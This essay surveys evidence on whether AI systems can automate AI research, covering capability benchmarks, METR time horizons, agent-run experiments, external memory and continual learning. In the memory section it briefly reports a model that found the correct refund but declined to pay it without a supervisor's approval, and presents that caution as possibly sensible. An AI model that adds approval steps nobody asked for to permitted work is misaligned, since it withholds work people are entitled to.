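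### A profile with a zero in it

Even accurate tests can mislead if nobody tests a model's weak abilities or if an average hides them. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) by testing a wide range of abilities. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To identify the abilities this requires, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have built up from test results.

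The result is a profile of ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100. They include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. Long-term memory counts as two abilities, storing new information and retrieving it. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5, from August 2025, was far stronger at mathematics and reasoning, but both models scored zero for long-term storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that, within storage, neither model got any credit for retaining associations between things, the meaning of what it had read, or exact wording. In retrieval, both scored 67 per cent for fluency and zero for avoiding made-up facts.

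These scores are out of date and come from models much weaker than Astra. They still show that reasoning can improve a great deal while storage doesn't improve at all, so a high reasoning score isn't evidence of a high storage score.

Researchers also disagreed about how to add such a profile up. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that a system could score 90 per cent for speed, retain nothing between sessions and still collect 9 points towards general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a stricter kind of average. GPT-5's four scores for working memory, for example, were 100, 0, 25 and 50. The ordinary average is

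(100 + 0 + 25 + 50) / 4 ≈ 43.8

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The published figure is 1.9, evidently because a tiny number replaces the zero.

Choosing between an ordinary average and a geometric mean is like choosing between Yudkowsky's two comparisons. In an ordinary average, a missing ability is like a low spot on a surface, and high scores elsewhere can make up for it. In a geometric mean, it is like a missing heart, because a zero on one ability makes the overall score zero. No formula can settle which is right for a system that builds successors. That requires going through the building work item by item, as in the dependency test.

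### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tests models on long tasks as well as short ones. It hires programmers and times them on tasks that take from seconds to many hours. One example, from the newsletter Understanding AI, is rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs fast on graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours. METR then has a model attempt the tasks and estimates the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. This length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

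GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, GPT-5 about three hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about twelve hours. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had in the spring of 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. According to Anthropic, that is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks.

METR doesn't have enough long tasks to locate the time horizons of the best models. It needs some tasks that a model can do and some that the model usually can't, and the best models now succeed at too many of the longest ones. In January 2026, METR released a new version of the suite that, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. Within months, the tasks were too short again. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the blogger foxphilip, explains that METR can't easily catch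 up because longer tasks cost more to build and validate.

A 16-hour horizon is good evidence that a model can work through a substantial piece of programming without losing track. This ability matters for a seed, and early language models lacked it, losing track within minutes. But the tasks in METR's suite still have clear instructions and a way to score the result, so they have become longer without becoming much more like research.

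At the 50 per cent success rate, a project that needs three such tasks in a row succeeds one time in eight. A builder can do much better if it notices each failure and tries again. It can often notice failures in programming, because the program crashes or a test fails, but a badly designed experiment may run without errors and produce a meaningless number.

### Carrying out an experiment

Many sources offer evidence that models can carry out experiments, and they mostly agree. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, since an engineer may have specified every function. But on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded without correction in 76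 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these cases, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little besides access, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

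A Claude model classified which sessions were successes. It may miss the same errors as the model that did the work, such as a certain kind of bug, and so count flawed work as successful. Anthropic also says that changes in what its staff ask for can temporarily shift the success rate.

OpenAI has made the boldest claim about this part of the work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour.

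According to the same post, over the preceding six months people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. An AI classifier judged success here too, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Human interns also need help, so the figure doesn't refute the claim, but it means that the supervisor deserves part of the credit for many of the successes. That may be good enough for a partial seed, but a strict seed would have to notice on its own when it needed correcting.

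Both companies have a stake in these results, and outsiders can't inspect the sessions. Better evidence comes from Kirgis et al., most of whom work at universities, at the UK's AI Security Institute or independently. They published the code and reviews from an experiment in which agents handled all the engineering in two research projects. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. They fixed every technical fault except a bug in the harness. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

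### Designing an experiment

That experiment turned out very differently when judged as research. Kirgis and colleagues wanted questions that had no published answer and judges who knew the subject well, so they took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

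The first question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. Answering the second meant building a detector for cases where the data going into a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data the model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips and full access to the web. It could also send its draft to AI reviewers.

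Both papers failed clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the detector paper got a 1. The agents started with ideas that the authors found similar to their own first approaches, but pursued them badly. They began with the most ambitious idea, tried it on a small data set that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped it when it failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

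Each agent could consult a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a referee. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave a fatal flaw about as much weight as a minor one, and they treated the most lenient review from the outside AI reviewers as reassurance. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

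Some of these failures seem to come from the missing abilities. The agents drifted away from their instructions as the days passed, and they had little sense of how long six days is, which people learn by working to deadlines. Other failures look more like poor judgement, which a better memory might not fix. The study's co-authors disagree about whether lack of creativity, bad judgement or premature commitment was to blame.

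Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. However, both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, produced nearly all the same failures. None of these runs used Astra or Fable 5.1. Newer models may not fail in the same way, but their higher scores on coding tests are weak evidence of that, since coding wasn't what went wrong.

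Anthropic got a more favourable result in April 2026, when it gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model performed worse under weak supervision than when trained on correct answers, and Anthropic measured how much of this gap the agents could close. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly 18,000 dollars.

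The main difference between the two studies is that Anthropic's agents had a score. After each experiment they could see how much of the gap they had closed, so they could discard a bad design and keep a good one without understanding exactly why it worked. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had only arguments to judge their work by, and they didn't know which ones to take seriously. Anthropic adds that humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and that the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

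Models can design experiments well when they have a reliable score to improve, but the evidence that they can do so without one is weak. How much this matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, a model with mediocre judgement could still improve its successors a good deal. It would be less likely to give them an ability that nobody yet knows how to produce, because there may be no established score for that ability.

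### Choosing the question

The experiment with the NeurIPS papers couldn't test whether agents choose good questions, because the researchers supplied the questions. There is little direct evidence on this skill.

The nearest thing to a test of this ability is a study in which Anthropic reviewed its researchers' sessions with Claude. The company found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong step, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human's step or the model's was better. It preferred the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51 per cent of cases, and the one proposed by Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64 per cent.

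Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, a model could beat the human's choice without having especially good judgment. Even a model that always advised changing course would look good on this sample. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a baseline for comparing models. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is therefore more informative than either number alone. But the test covers only the next step in an investigation already under way, which is a much smaller decision than which investigation to begin.

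Records of what staff delegate support the same conclusion. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by phase of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. These records measure how OpenAI uses its agents, which may be better at planning than their users have discovered. But researchers who delegate so much other work presumably have some reason to do the planning themselves.

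Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, that tries to measure AI's involvement in all of Anthropic's AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic has found no area of its work at AL5, where a system would find the problem itself, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution.

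A task can therefore count as AI-led even if a human thought of it. The 26 per cent figure is a sign that Claude can take on larger assignments than before, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude could set them. The ratings also call for caution because Anthropic had its own models produce them from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Ratings that were too generous by a constant amount would not explain the rise, but if newer Claude models write fuller and more confident records of their work, part of the rise could come from that change.

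Asking people isn't a reliable alternative to test scores. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and criticised the company for relying on a survey of its own staff. METR's earlier research had found that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader complaint that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research is what companies choose to release.

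From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR wrote in its 5 November report that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw significant "signs of life", which suggests that this could change soon. Readers can't judge how strong those signs are, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

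## Memory outside the model's weights

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment drifted from their instructions as the days passed. An agent that works for six days produces far more text than fits in its context window. The information it can use on the last day depends on what a person or program saved and whether that text gets back into the window.

During a session, a model also stores intermediate calculations so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which introduces a test of long-term memory, points out that this internal state disappears when the interaction ends. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between accessed text, which is in the window now, and accessible text, which the model can reach only through its tools. The window holds up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), while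 the accessible text can run to ten million or more. Models also tend to perform worse as the window fills, a problem researchers call context rot.

When the context window is full, the harness can delete the oldest text (truncation) or have a model replace it with a summary (compaction). Between sessions, only files and databases remain. An agent can open a file by name, search for a word, or run a program over the whole store. Many systems instead use embedding retrieval, in which software converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

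### How a fact gets lost

In the year-long project described earlier, the agent gets an error message about the faulty data file in February. In October, it needs this information to trace the experiment's failure to the file rather than the idea. It can lose the information at four points along the way.

An agent may never write down a fact it will need later. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured how much this hurts performance in simulated office work. In one of their tasks, a customer agrees to a partial refund in one session and the agent has to pay that exact amount in a later one. A program checks that the amount appears nowhere else. Without memory, a small OpenAI model failed every task of this kind. So did Claude Opus 4.8 in a spot check, which suggests that a stronger model can't infer a fact it no longer has. With memory, the small model succeeded on 55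 to 100 per cent of the easiest tasks.

A summary may leave the fact out. When Mishra and Mishra used a crude summariser that just cut text off, success on facts that had changed since the first session was 0, 15 and 0 per cent in their three areas of work. With summaries written by a language model, it was 100, 70 and 100 per cent. But those tasks involved refunds and addresses, which are obviously worth keeping, whereas the importance of the data file was not obvious in February. Fox and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which saving less makes the store easier to search but discards details whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight.

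Retrieval may miss the fact or fetch an outdated version. If a customer moves house twice, embedding retrieval can return all the addresses without showing which is the latest. Success on such tasks ranged from 30 to 95 per cent, depending on the model and the area of work. One system scored 45, 90 and 75 per cent in three runs on the same kind of task. A store that overwrites the old value was more consistent, scoring 70 to 100 per cent.

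Finally, the agent may fail to use a fact that is in its context window. Embedding retrieval put the correct value in the window in 55 of the harder episodes, but the small model acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the checking program sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better, with 75 per cent success using retrieval and 100 per cent using summaries. Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the right refund and then declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval. The test counted this as a failure, but it was at most a failure to follow instructions, and the caution may have been sensible.

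### One model, two harnesses

The best-known demonstration of how much memory matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation behind the benchmark, people can solve all the games. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The benchmark rewards learning from few actions. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

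S = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many gets 0.01. Later levels count for more.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to figure the game out again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

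OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways itself. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the reasoning between moves and compact long histories. Astra's weights were the same in both. The rows below give its scores at different settings for how much it reasons:

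| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different rows, but the gap within each row is about as large or larger. The adapter runs, which scored higher, also used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

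After each move in the Standard harness, Astra had only the notes it had chosen to write, which lowered its score by 36 points at maximum effort. Astra could clearly reason well enough to solve the games, since it solved nearly all of them when its earlier reasoning stayed available. The adapter gave it no hints. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers.

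The bottom row of the table is harder to explain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning set to none, there should be little to preserve, so compaction may account for most of the gain, but ARC Prize did not report the effects of the two features separately. TNW also admits it published a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8, which came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, so the newer model was much better even without the extra memory.

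For both scores, Astra only had to remember what it had learned within a single game. OpenAI's engineers, not Astra, built the features that closed the gap.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But when ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. Work in a laboratory or an office rarely meets these conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, was also impressed.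 In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed the explicit models that Astra built of each game, but said the key question was how robust that ability is.

### Tools that Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize also tried Astra in Fox and colleagues' harness, which gives the model a sandbox where it can run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a plan, and it kept persistent notes. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program called maze_solver.py. It then wrote another for combat and a third for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

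This is a small example of a model supplying an ability it lacked. Astra found that it needed a way to track patrols, built a tool to do so, and used it in the same game without any change to its weights. But each tool served only one game, and ARC Prize cautions that the results come from the model and its tools together.

The harness also automatically logged every move and the resulting board, so Astra did not have to decide what to record. Fox and colleagues measured how much the log helps by running GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on the public games with and without it. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 per cent with only the notes and files it wrote for itself, and 41.2 per cent with the log. When they erased its workspace after every call, its score without the log fell to 19.9 per cent, while its score with the log hardly changed. Its own notes therefore added about 4 points, and the complete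 log added about 17.

However, an agent that could only open and read the log scored 23.1 per cent, no better than one without it. Adding a search command raised the score to 27.2 per cent, and letting the agent analyse the log with Python programs raised it to 38.3 per cent. Logs could exceed 300,000 lines, so an agent had to find the few that mattered, and reasoning models are very good at writing short programs that do this. In one game where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log got full marks in all five attempts, compared with an average of 34.2 per cent without it.

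Fox and colleagues also used NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, to test memory that lasts beyond a single game. Each agent played the same dungeon five times. The score is the share of human players who went on to win after getting as far as the agent did. In the first attempt, when there were no earlier games to consult, the log gave only a modest advantage. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5 per cent with a log that carried over between games and 13.5 per cent without one. Luck doesn't explain why the gap between the two agents widened, though the best of five attempts is bound to be higher than the first, whatever the agent remembers.

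### Whether a model's own notes help it later

A log of moves takes up a lot of space, and most of it is useless. A natural solution is to have the model read its records after each task and write down the lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested whether these lessons help. Their agents did household chores in a text simulation, shopped on a mock website and carried out simple science experiments. They used three open models and updated their memories over ten rounds, and the researchers then tested them on new tasks. The table gives average success over the nine combinations of model and type of task:

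| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice for each new task | 59.9% |

The first figure is the average of the published scores for ReAct, an agent with no memory between tasks. Every kind of memory helped on average, but agents that kept both lessons and records did worse than agents that kept only records. In the most successful design, the agent could draw advice for its current task from its old records, and it discarded the advice afterwards.

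Wang and colleagues tested the effect of keeping lessons by comparing versions that differed only in whether they stored the advice or discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. On household chores, it raised the success rate by only 3 points for a strong model but by 28 for a weaker one. With stored advice, the weaker model succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with no memory at all.

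Wang and colleagues explain this with a loop they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent stores the rule that a training method never works after one bad experiment. The rule keeps it from trying the method properly, so its later records contain no successes with it. When the agent reviews those records, it arrives at the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't help, because its effects remain in the records. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence against storing lessons. Flawed lessons tended to follow earlier flawed lessons, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

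Models also tend to read too much into what they record. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark related to anxiety, numbers or forms during a chat about something else, such as organising a garage. The models then wrote notes for their own later use. Depending on the model, 78 to 100 per cent of the notes described the remark as a lasting trait of the user. The effect on later answers was small. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek's model clearly left out more information that the user needed, by 8 percentage points.

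These tests suggest that models are better at recording facts than at drawing lessons from them. If a customer moves, a summary that replaces the old address with the new one is correct. A lesson is a claim about cases the model hasn't seen, so it may be false even if the model recorded everything accurately. Software can't easily catch such mistakes. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) presents a system in which agents successfully organize their lasting memory into documents by topic. The system can check that each entry refers to real evidence, but not that the entry is true or complete.

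### A forgetful model as a designer of memory

A simple note-keeping program passes the dependency test, but a good memory system takes many attempts to build. A designer that can't remember its earlier attempts can build one only if something else records which versions failed and why.

In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026), GPT-5 designed memory systems, written as Python programs, for agents that play text games. An archive outside the model's weights kept the code, score and logs of every design. In each round, GPT-5 read up to five earlier designs, proposed changes, wrote the new code and fixed its errors. After 11 rounds and 43 designs, the researchers tested the best design for each of four games on new tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the player. The average success rate was 53.9 per cent, compared with 48.6 per cent for the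 best human-designed memory system and 41.1 per cent with no memory. A human design did better in one of the four games.

Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, got a similar result for memory of conversations. Their search began with minimal programs, including one that stored nothing. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the best program it found answered 87.9 per cent correctly, compared with 80.8 per cent for the best human design, which did about as well as giving the model the full conversation. The programs it found repeatedly kept the raw conversations, because extracted notes left out details. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about records and lessons.

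The margin is probably slightly overstated, because Ding and colleagues chose the final program by its score on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. When they ran the LoCoMo programs unchanged on a different test, the programs beat the five human-designed memory systems but did no better than plain embedding retrieval.

A model with weak lasting memory can build a good memory system if it has an archive and a quick way to score each attempt. In both experiments, people supplied those and the search procedure, so the model is a partial seed at most. Scoring would be the hardest of these for the model to supply itself if the memory were meant to support a year of research. Questions about a conversation have known answers, so a program can check thousands of responses in a day. Testing whether a memory system improved a year-long project would take a year, unless someone found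 a shorter test that predicts the result.

Notes can't hold knowledge that nobody can put into words, such as the intuition of Aschenbrenner's senior researcher. A file of past experiments is also a poor substitute for training on them, because only a few fit in the context window at a time, and the model has to work out again in every session what they have in common.

AI research itself provides some evidence of this limit. The newsletter Turing Post describes a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere in which agents trained other models. Memory, written skills and feedback made the agents better at carrying out a training plan. On a coding test, the models they trained scored 62.8 per cent with this help and 41.4 per cent without it. But agents tried a different strategy in only about 2 per cent of cases, and the extra experience did not make them more likely to abandon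 a poor one. This may be a problem of judgement more than memory, but people usually acquire that kind of judgement through experience.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model may limit what any memory program can do. They suggest that future systems could design and train new kinds of model with memory built in.

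## Learning that changes the model's weights

A developer who wants to build memory into a model itself has to let its weights change after release. Developers normally keep a released model's weights fixed, even though the training software could update them at any time and can train on recent conversations as easily as on books. One reason for keeping them fixed is that teaching a network something new often damages what it already knew. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have known about it since at least 1989.

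### Why developers leave the weights alone

A toy model with only two weights is enough to produce the problem. The model takes two numbers, x and y, and answers

a·x + b·y

where the weights are currently a = 1 and b = 0. It knows one old fact, that the right answer for the input (1, 0) is 1. It now has to learn that the right answer for (1, 1) is 3. Its present answer is 1, which is too low by 2. Both weights contributed equally to the error, so the training algorithm raises both by the same amount, to a = 2 and b = 1. The new answer is now correct. But the model's answer to the old question has gone from 1 to 2, although nobody trained it on that question.

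One pair of weights, a = 1 and b = 2, gets both facts right. Training on the new example missed this pair because that example contains no information about the old one. If the algorithm now returns to the old example, it corrects a to 1, which makes the new answer too low by 1. A second pass over the new example then brings both weights to 1.5. If the algorithm keeps alternating, the errors halve each round and the weights approach 1 and 2. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay. In a language model, billions of weights each contribute to many abilities, and there are trillions of old examples.

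Even if nothing were forgotten, the developer would still have to decide what the model should learn from a conversation. Few users report whether the advice they got turned out to be right, and some feedback is misleading. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight methods, includes a task in which a model reads companies' annual reports and predicts whether each company's share price will rise over the next 30 days. A standard reinforcement learning method made the model worse at this for both past and future years. A share price can rise for reasons that aren't in the report, so the method sometimes rewarded bad reasoning.

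*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, not that the update takes computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests all apply to one particular set of weights, and nobody knows whether they still hold after an update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, therefore recommends updating the weights infrequently and running regression tests around each update to check that everything that used to work still does. It also warns that training on private conversations might expose them, because people can sometimes extract memorised text from a model.

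### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting in nearly the simplest possible case. They taught a small open model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another, changing the weights each time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions were new to the model, and some required it to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model got no credit if it replied only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, without concluding that the vessel would melt.

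They compared several ways of teaching. The crudest repeated the fact in two fixed formats. Another used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They also tried distillation, in which a copy of the model that has the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher, and the student learns to imitate it without seeing the fact. After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen:

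| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the student wrote (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later facts. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, it correctly answered 44 to 48 per cent of questions about the original fact when it learned the later ones from varied examples, but only 8 to 9 per cent when it learned them from repeated statements. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference.

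Even when the model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically kept 69 per cent of the increase in probability that training had given to the statement of that fact. Some of the forgetting therefore looks like lost access, but the model still can't use those facts.

These results are sobering, since people learn far more than twenty sentences' worth in a week at work. They are also partly encouraging for a builder, because the best method depended on good training examples, which a language model can write, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in this experiment.

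### Ways to forget less

Replay is the obvious remedy for a company that still has its original training data, but outsiders who adapt an open model often don't have that data. *CLaaS* (2026) describes two older ways to replay without the full data: keeping a few examples from each earlier task, or having the model generate substitutes. Its own system replays experience the model has gathered while in use.

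Another approach is to change fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small module alongside them. If a layer's weights form a grid W with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces W with

W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the module has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Smaller changes tend to do less damage, but O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for their main experiments and still found severe forgetting. They also tried pushing each new module to use different directions from the earlier ones, so that the changes would interfere less. This raised accuracy on the harder questions only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent, too little to establish a benefit.

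*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to one part of the network. At each step, training raises the probability of the word that came next and lowers that of every other word. If a developer continues training a model on Korean text, for instance, training only lowers the probability of words that never occur in that text. Each push on the weights is tiny, but Adam, a common training algorithm, scales its steps according to the recent size of the pushes on each weight, so these tiny pushes become full-sized changes. A one-line correction removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings (training was unstable in the eighth). Together with replay, it removed about 80 per cent in a test with Korean text. The correction must be applied during training, since repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent.

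Some methods train the model while it answers. In-place test-time training makes a small update to the weights for each input and then resets them. In the share price task, its accuracy was never clearly different from the untrained model's. This is unsurprising, because a model that resets after each report can't carry what it learned over to the next.

SEAL, a 2025 method from researchers at MIT, had a model write its own training material about a new text and then train on it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing material that improved its performance after the update. The model still lost earlier knowledge as the updates accumulated. Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, changed the architecture so that some parts of the network update often and others rarely. The parts that update often can absorb new experience while the others preserve older knowledge. Both projects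 used models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

The eight-method comparison, run mainly on Qwen3-8B, suggests that no current technique works well in every case. On a sequence of three unrelated tasks, only self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, ended with every score at or above its starting level. But when the researchers gave the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia, self-distillation roughly halved its score on facts that had *not* changed, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best among the methods that alter weights, but it was the method that failed on share prices. A method that only rewrote the prompt learned financial questions very fast but lost nearly all of the gain when it moved on to biology. So lessons stored as text outside the weights can also be lost if each new lesson overwrites the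 last.

None of these measurements comes from a frontier model. The largest model the researchers updated had 12 billion weights, and CLaaS cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow. The closest commercial example may be Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor updates as often as every five hours, using reinforcement learning on data from real use. But Composer does one kind of work, in which tests and users' edits provide unusually good feedback, and Cursor's engineers run the process. Most frontier systems still don't update their weights from use. Companies don't publish everything they try, so their internal systems may be more advanced.

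### How much the gap matters

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his show. They were passable at picking clips and tidying transcripts but never got better, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things. He compared correcting a model through its instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one longer written instructions. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

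Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found another reason for doubt in how the laboratories were spending their money. They were paying an industry to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that there would be little point in teaching these skills one at a time if a human-like learner were close. This is weak evidence about what the laboratories expect, because they also need products to sell in the meantime.

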